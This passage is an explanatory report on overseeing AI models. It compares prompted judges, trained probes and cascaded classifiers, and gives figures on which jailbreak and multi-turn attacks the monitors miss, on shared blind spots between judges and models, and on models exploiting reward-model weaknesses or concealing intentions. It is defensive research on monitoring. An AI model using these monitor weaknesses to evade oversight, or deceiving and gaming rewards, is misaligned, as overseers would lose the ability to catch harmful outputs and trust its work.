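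A model trained on the target data can also learn a cue that happens to predict the answer. In the GENIES sycophancy datasets, the correct answers correlate perfectly with particular prompts, so a model could score 100% without recognizing flattery. Clymer and colleagues measured the ceiling on a separate reference dataset with those prompts removed. For most targets, they used the target itself as the reference, so any cue they didn't notice still raises the ceiling.

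Conversely, weak training can miss an ability the model has. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) gives an example from TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was about 60% accurate with a zero-shot prompt. A CCS probe reached only 63%, even with the best layer and the better of its two directions, while fine-tuning on correct labels reached 92%. Someone who took the probe's accuracy as the ceiling would have wrongly concluded that there was little left to elicit.

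The best training method depends on the target dataset. LoRA gave the highest target-trained accuracy on 81% of the GENIES target datasets and Mass Mean Shift on another 13%, so a ceiling based on LoRA alone would have been too low on about one target in five. Clymer and colleagues first defined the GENIES ceiling using source and target data together, which would guarantee that no source-trained model could beat it. They dropped the source data because including it usually lowered accuracy, so a source-trained model can beat the ceiling, as one of Le and colleagues' models did on PKU-SafeRLHF.

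If the estimate of the ceiling is too high, the experimenter will blame the source data for a failure that no source data could have prevented. A judge with unused ability will seem to have reached its limit if the estimate is too low.

Plotting target accuracy against the number of target labels helps show whether the model already had the ability or had to learn it. A jump after a handful of examples suggests the model already had it, as with the six target examples that changed most GENIES results. A slow rise over thousands of examples looks more like learning. A jump is not conclusive, because the model can also pick up a simple cue from a few examples.

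### Training a model on labels it produced itself

Another way to avoid teaching the model the answers is to train it without outside labels. If it improves after training on its own labels, the improvement must come mostly from abilities it already had but wasn't using in its zero-shot answers.

Wen and colleagues do this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a search for a set of labels that fit together. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

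U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures how well the base model can predict each label from the others, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. For example, a dataset might contain the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", together with the reverse of each. The contradiction count stops a claim and its reverse from both being labelled true. Predictability then favours labelling the two original claims as true, because both fit the model's concept of harmlessness.

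The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier examples, which limits the effect of poor initial labels. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels.

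The table gives accuracy (%) for Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the math task and 70 billion for the others. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school math problem is correct. In Alpaca, it judges which of two chat responses is more helpful and harmless, and in the last task, which of two blog posts a man wrote. The team got the GPT-4o labels by prompting GPT-4o ten times for each example and taking the majority answer.

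| Task | Base model, zero-shot | Human labels | GPT-4o labels | Own labels (ICM) | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | – |
| Author gender | about 65 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the model's own labels recovered about 96% of the gap between the zero-shot prompt and true labels. On Alpaca, they beat the human labels by 2.5 points, so a ceiling based on human labels would have been too low. Each Alpaca training pair had only one human annotation, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people.

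The comparison with chat models is closest to the overseer's situation. Wen and colleagues also prompted the extensively post-trained chat versions of these models zero-shot, and report that ICM beat them by a large margin on the first three tasks. The chat models also fell short of what the base model could do on author gender. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei likewise report that ICM outperformed both base and chatbot baselines in tests of moral judgment with three datasets and four language models. At least on these tasks, prompting a post-trained judge doesn't elicit everything the underlying model can do.

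How surprising this is depends on what the chat models had been trained on. In the paper, Wen and colleagues infer from the benchmarks' popularity that developers have already optimized chat models for them. In the blog post *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the Llama chat model was not directly trained on these tasks. A different prompt might also have raised its score.

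ICM had an advantage over a zero-shot judge because it used more than 2,000 unlabelled target examples on each of the first three tasks. The GENIES rules would not allow this. The results therefore show that the model had ability that prompting did not elicit, but they do not show that a reward model trained on some other source could have elicited it.

Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of labelled comparisons. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the starting model, human labels beat ICM's on average. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the one trained on human labels reached 66%. The human labels may have taught Claude 4 Sonnet something, or ICM may have failed to bring out an ability the model already had. The accuracies fit both explanations. An earlier version of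 the paper reported the opposite result with Claude 3 Haiku and a much larger dataset. The reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0%, and the one trained with them scored 72.2%.

The number of human labels mattered too. When the human-labelled set had only 512 pairs, the reward model trained on 5,000 of ICM's labels beat the one trained on human labels by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 650 labels used to set a GENIES ceiling may be enough for a single narrow task, but on something as broad as RewardBench, a ceiling based on so few labels could be much too low.

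### How much a better prompt would recover

A poor prompt inflates headroom, as does a ceiling that is set too high. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts used for ICM were flawed because they ended with a space. Llama's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the start of the following word, so text that ends in a separate space is usually followed by a number. Given "The capital of France is" and a trailing space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and few-shot accuracy more. On author gender, they measured zero-shot accuracy of about 75% and a ceiling of about 78%, which leaves about 3 points of headroom, compared with 15 in the original figures. They aren't sure that the prompt format explains the whole difference.

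They also put a few target examples in the prompt with random labels. These labels don't indicate the right answers, but the examples show the model what the task looks like and how to reply. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the zero-shot prompt and a prompt with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example performed within a point of correct labels. Much of the base models' room for improvement therefore came from not recognizing the task, which is a smaller problem for an instruction-tuned judge.

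Some headroom remained on the math task, where random labels reached about 61% and correct ones about 68%. Shrivastava and colleagues closed most of the gap in cases like this by having the model label examples, removing contradictions, and using the results as examples for the next round. Fine-tuning with this method recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on about 2,000 correct labels. The case that the model has unused ability therefore doesn't depend on ICM, which Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing. With ICM's published code and original settings, accuracy on Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%.

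The TruthfulQA result also calls for caution because the rule against contradictions on that dataset used the true labels to decide which answers belong together. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the rule forces London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to share a label. If the model confidently marks one of them as false, the rule gives the others the correct label too. This probably accounts for only part of the gain, since Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

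### When nobody has trusted labels

For research proposals, the overseer can't calculate headroom, because both the supervised ceiling and zero-shot accuracy require correct target labels. Canavan and colleagues could report supervised ceilings only because their tasks had known answers.

Substituting human judgments can hide headroom that exists. The author-gender task shows how, because the bloggers reported their own gender but readers are bad at guessing it. Five annotators were right on only 60% of a sample of test pairs. If a judge has accuracy a, the labels have accuracy h, and their errors are independent, the judge agrees with the labels at the rate

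ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

If the annotators are right on 60% of pairs (h = 0.60) and the judge's errors are independent of theirs, a judge that is 65% accurate agrees with the labels 53% of the time, and one that is 80% accurate agrees 56% of the time. A 15-point gain in accuracy therefore appears as a 3-point gain in agreement, which an overseer could easily dismiss as noise. Shared errors are worse, because a model that copied every one of the annotators' answers would agree with the labels 100% of the time and look like the best judge available, while being right on only 60% of pairs.

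A model's own labels can replace the labels used for training, but not those used for scoring. Shrivastava and colleagues could see the Alpaca labels collapse because they had the correct answers. An overseer without those answers would not know when to stop the search or whether it had failed.

Labels can also be consistent with each other but express the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A similar failure could occur with research proposals if the model's most prominent idea of a good proposal is one that reviewers find convincing. Shrivastava and colleagues also warn about widely held human beliefs that are consistent but false.

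If training on such labels changes the judge's verdicts on research proposals, the overseer learns that the model can give verdicts other than its zero-shot ones, but not which set is more accurate. If the verdicts stay the same, the model may already be judging as well as it can, or the method may have failed to elicit better verdicts. For some proposals, the model may have no definite best verdict to elicit. Canavan and colleagues give vague conceptual research questions as an example of tasks that a model may lack the knowledge to answer decisively.

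The nearest substitute is to measure headroom on tasks that people judge badly but whose answers are known. One such task is identifying an author's gender from their writing. Clymer and colleagues suggest another, predicting the next word of a text, which language models already do better than people. Both tasks differ from judging research because a model's training text contains a vast number of examples of how people write and which word comes next, but far fewer of which untried research plans would have worked.

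## Choosing between prompting, training and a combination for oversight

An overseer who needs verdicts on research proposals can prompt a judge, train a reward model or probe, or combine the two by having a trained model that uses little compute handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a prompted judge. None of these is best on every task, so the overseer has to measure how well each one performs. The overseer should test the prompted judge first, because that takes little effort and gives a baseline that a trained model would have to beat.

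### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide how accurate the verdicts must be, and how large a lead would make training worthwhile.
2. Measure the best zero-shot judge on graded samples from several domains, as close as possible to the real task.
3. Train a probe or adapter, and test it on whole domains left out of its training.
4. Use the trained model only if its lead over the judge survives on domains it has not seen. Check the worst domain as well as the average.
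5. Repeat the comparison when the incoming data change or a new model replaces the overseen one.

In the second step, the information given to the judge can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found this on seven public benchmarks with three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that wasn't given the material the answers had to follow, its answers on instruction-following and question answering became worse. A judge of research proposals would therefore need the earlier results that a proposal relies on, though perhaps not all of them, since about a tenth of the source material provided almost all of the benefit in these tests.

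Rewording the prompt may help less. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to their original prompt for detecting requests related to cyberattacks. Some missed fewer of these requests but raised more false alarms, and none beat the original on both measures.

The overseer should also measure what the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that studies of agreement with people ask whether a judge ranks like a human, and recommends using the judge's measured miss rate to correct the quality it reports. The standard correction is

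true failure rate = (reported rate − a) / (c − a)

where c is the share of real failures that the judge catches and a is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose a judge reports that 5% of outputs are failures. If it catches only 20% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, the true rate is 0.04 / 0.19, or about 21%.

The fifth step is most urgent for probes, because they read one model's activations and need retraining when that model changes. A prompted judge will still run after the change, but its accuracy may fall if the new model makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

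### Where labels from the task clearly pay

Having trusted labels from the target distribution is the best reason to train, and even a few dozen improved the probes for high-stakes conversations. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with more labels. The task is to decide whether a passage from a French court decision applies a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. A keyword search can find explicit citations, but not these implicit ones.

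Three legal experts labelled 1,015 pairs of passages and articles, of which 450 were implicit citations. The study compares methods by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four kinds of outcome:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong yes and no answers. A perfect classifier scores 1, one whose answers are unrelated to the labels scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

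| Method | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| SaulLM-7B, trained classifier | 74% | 0.47 |
| Word frequencies, trained classifier | 71% | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, zero-shot | 63% | 0.31 |
| SaulLM-7B, zero-shot | 46% | 0.03 |

SaulLM-7B is a 7-billion-parameter language model with extra training on legal text. Floro and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained a logistic regression on its internal representations. When they prompted the same model instead, it was nearly useless because it answered yes to 95% of the pairs. Qwen-2.5-32B was the best of ten prompted models, but a classifier that only counts words beat it.

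Part of the gap may come from the prompted models' threshold for answering yes. Comparing each model's probabilities for yes and no, with a cutoff set using a few labeled examples, might have narrowed the gap. Adding retrieved examples to the prompt barely helped the three best prompted models, raising their MCC by at most 0.02.

Two features of the study favour training. The training and test passages came from the same collection, though never from the same court decision, so there was no real distribution shift. The team also kept only candidate pairs that OpenAI's o3 model had classified as implicit citations. Every negative example is therefore one that a strong language model got wrong, and similar models are likely to get it wrong too. The result shows that labels can help when the overseer has them for the actual task, but not that a classifier trained on French civil law would beat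 a prompted judge on another area of law.

Training also did not resolve the hardest cases. The two main annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, and those pairs produced 45 of the 66 false positives from the study's best combination of trained models. This is partly because the disputed pairs include 56% of all the negatives, but the false positive rate was also higher on disputed negatives (14.3%) than on the others (8.4%). An overseer whose experts disagree about some research proposals should expect a model trained on their verdicts to have similar trouble with those proposals.

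### Other reasons to train

Probes need far less computation than a separate model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. A fine-tuned judge doesn't have this advantage over a prompted judge of the same size, since both have to process the text.

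A second reason is the need for very few false alarms. A monitor that reads millions of harmless requests is unusable if it flags even 1% of them. An overseer can raise the threshold on a probe's score until the false alarm rate is acceptable, but can't do this with a judge that returns only yes or no. In Kramár and colleagues' main results, which give heavy weight to false alarms on ordinary requests and some weight to missed attacks, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and their selected probe 2.64%. When they cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth and reset the probe's threshold, the probe's error was 0.88%, while Flash's was 1.32% with the same verdicts as before. A prompted judge that reports a Yes/No score would also have an adjustable threshold, so the overseer should try that before training anything.

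Labelled examples can convey rules that are hard to state in a prompt. An expert may recognize a promising research plan, for instance, without being able to write down the criteria. The French task is similar, since the experts had to separate a court's legal reasoning from its description of the facts. But examples convey an unstated rule only if they don't fit other rules too, and the overseer can't easily check this when nobody has written the rule down.

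Poor calibration is a weaker reason to train a new model. In GENIES, Clymer and colleagues got probabilities from Mass Mean Shift by fitting a logistic function to its raw scores on source data. An overseer can do the same with a prompted judge's Yes/No scores, which takes far fewer labels than training a reward model. However, the fit may not hold after a distribution shift. In the French study, the trained models' calibration error was about twice as high on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, so their probabilities were less reliable on the pairs where an overseer would most need them.

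If the overseer trains a judge that answers written questions, training it further on general instruction data afterwards helps it keep following the question in its prompt.

### How a cascade works

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and a more expensive one only where needed. Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a prompted Gemini model in four steps:

1. The overseen model processes a request, which produces the activations that the probe needs.
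2. The probe turns those activations into a score.
3. If the score is below a lower threshold, the system accepts the request. If it is above an upper threshold, the system flags it.
4. If the score falls between the thresholds, the prompted model decides.

To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every case to the prompted model. They then move cases to the probe in steps, taking them from either the lowest or the highest scores, whichever adds less error per call saved. Error can fall at first, because the probe gets some of those cases right when the prompted model gets them wrong.

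Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from the AI developer Anthropic, use one threshold. Anything below it passes as harmless, and the second classifier decides everything else. The average cost per request is

C = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first classifier, C₂ is the cost of the second and f is the fraction of requests that reach the second.

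Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A language-model judge costs $0.01 per request and a probe $0.00001. The judge catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The probe passes 10% of all traffic to the judge, including 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests. The last column assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the probe's scores.

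| | Judge on everything | Probe, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the judge reads | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Daily cost | $10,000 | $1,010 |
| Harmful requests caught | 800 | 760 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | about 990 |

The cascade costs about a tenth as much. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the judge, so a probe ten times cheaper would save only $9 a day, while sending the judge 5% of traffic instead of 10% would save $500. The cascade also misses 40 more harmful requests, and even a better judge can't catch the 50 that the probe never passes on.

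The drop in false alarms depends on the independence assumption. If the harmless requests that the judge wrongly flags also get high probe scores, most of the 9,990 false alarms will reach the judge and remain. The same assumption affects missed attacks. If the judge would have missed all 50 harmful requests that the probe did not pass on, the cascade still catches 800.

### What cascades achieved at Google and Anthropic

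Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, then tested them on new kinds of data. The table shows error rates for a simple linear probe that averages over the whole text, the probe they selected, and prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test set | Linear probe (%) | Selected probe (%) | Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
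| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because a short attack barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe avoids this by scoring short windows of text and taking the highest score. It beats Flash on long prompts and known jailbreaks but trails it on conversations and rewritten attacks. An overseer who tested only the linear probe would have concluded that training fails after this shift, even though the failure came largely from the probe's design.

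Combining the selected probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash at the most accurate setting as 8% in some places and 3% in another. The accuracy gain is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the team chose the best setting using the test results. The cost saving is much larger than any of these uncertainties.

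The 2025 Anthropic study tested cascades on requests for information about biological weapons. The simplest first stages were probes. One keeps a running average of the token scores, giving the newest token half the weight, and uses the highest average reached. Another first stage reuses almost all of the overseen model's computation and retrains only the final layer. On its own, the retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that cost about a quarter as much as the overseen model. In a cascade, the retrained layer and the running-average probe each cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. These savings were calculated from illustrative figures because Anthropic kept the true costs confidential.

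Validation data would have been a poor guide to the classifiers that use less compute. Those with only the last layers retrained had much higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test, which included new kinds of attack. This is another reason to choose a classifier by its performance on whole held-out domains.

By 2026, Anthropic had tested a cascade on live traffic without letting it block any requests. An earlier version used a small language model as the first stage, which cost about a third as much per request as the second stage and sent it about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per request, that version costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 on average, and the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Replacing the small model with a probe left the first stage with almost no cost. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average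 cost fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was. The system combines the scores from both stages for requests that reach the second, and it flagged 0.05% of traffic.

There is only weak evidence that this version is also harder to attack. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is unsurprising even if this version were no harder to attack.

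Both Anthropic cascades used a trained classifier as the second stage, so only the Google results show what a probe adds to a prompted judge. The Anthropic work helps explain why probes are useful in combination with other monitors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that, on attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

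Other cheap classifiers may add less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two commercial decision models, which are cheaper and faster than language-model judges. The decision models tended to make the same mistakes as the judges, and cascades that combined the two kinds gained little.

A distribution shift can also undermine a cascade in a way that average accuracy doesn't reveal. The prompted judge receives only the cases that the first stage flags as uncertain or, in Anthropic's version, as suspicious. If the first stage has learned a shortcut, it may be confidently wrong on the target distribution, and those cases will never reach the judge. The overseer can guard against this by also sending the judge a random sample of confident cases. In the invented example, checking 1% of the 900,000 requests that the probe holds back would cost $90 a day. Harmful requests are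 so rare among them that the sample would reveal a large failure but not a small one.

### Disagreement over strategy

Researchers disagree about what to work on next. Clymer and colleagues emphasize that source labels often fit several concepts, such as following instructions and imitating an agreeable person, and that models often learn the wrong one. If so, overseers can't rely on labels for observed behaviour to identify the intended rule. They would need better interpretability methods, which show what a model represents internally and which of those representations it uses.

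The GENIES results are better evidence that reward models learn the wrong rule than that interpretability fixes the problem. The best method based on internal representations only modestly outperformed LoRA, and a few target examples that contradicted the wrong rule were often enough to change the result. The argument for interpretability is strongest when the overseer can't supply such examples because nobody knows what the wrong rule is.

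Others, including some researchers who build probes, would prompt a language model for most classification tasks and use a probe only for reasons such as cost, criteria that are hard to express in a prompt, poor calibration, or distrust of what the model writes. A model that conceals its intentions might answer a direct question falsely while its activations still reveal the truth. In that case, lower accuracy on ordinary tests wouldn't rule out using a probe, because those tests contain no attempt to deceive.

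A third approach is to improve the general judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak's results suggest that an overseer may gain more by giving the judge the right material than by paying for a better one. This kind of improvement also transfers to new tasks more easily than a set of labels.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a prompted judge applies the criterion in its prompt or something that merely correlates with it. If it applies the stated criterion, better prompts and material should be enough for many tasks. But mentioning a professor's opinion in the prompt distracted Canavan and colleagues' zero-shot base models as well as their probes. Clymer and colleagues' concern therefore also applies to prompted judges, even though no one trained them on the overseer's labels. The overseer can test for this problem with pairs in which the criterion and its likely substitute favor different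 answers, such as a well-written proposal with a fatal flaw and a clumsily written one without it.

### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

Even when training fails to beat a prompted judge, the overseer should rely on the judge only if it meets the accuracy requirement set in the first step. On the GENIES task reward_seeking, every trained method roughly tied with a baseline that was no better than chance. If that baseline had been a prompted judge, the tie would have been no reason to trust its verdicts.

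Even a judge that meets the requirement may be wrong in the same places as the model it oversees. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, for questions with two possible answers, it is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

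Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

Nine judges marked other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Even after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. A natural explanation is that a judge with the same misconception as the model will mark the wrong answer as right. The study is correlational, so other shared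 traits, such as writing style, could contribute.

Choosing a judge from another developer should reduce the overlap in errors but not eliminate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models with the same developer or base architecture, and among more accurate models. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In medicine, the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text containing errors that neither model can recognize.

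Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would give the same information is roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

which is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find these errors and to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

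The most worrying example for research proposals comes from *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. Experts ranked the human drafts first. A Qwen judge rated the human drafts 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, where a higher rating means winning more comparisons. The judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, but agreed less well on support for claims and suggestions for research. An overseer who tested the judge only on coverage would have greatly overestimated it.

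A trained model that only ties with the judge can still be worth keeping if the two make different errors. Suppose both are right on 75% of proposal pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of pairs and are right on 90% of those, so people can concentrate on the rest. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are right only 75% of the time. The overseer should therefore use a graded sample to compare their mistakes as well as their accuracy.

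The requirement is stricter if developers use the verdicts to train the overseen model. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model would then have to generalize well in the worst case, because the model being trained may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The same is true of a prompted judge. If neither method is accurate enough, the overseer can still use one to decide which proposals people should read first, but should not use it to approve proposals or reward the model that writes them.
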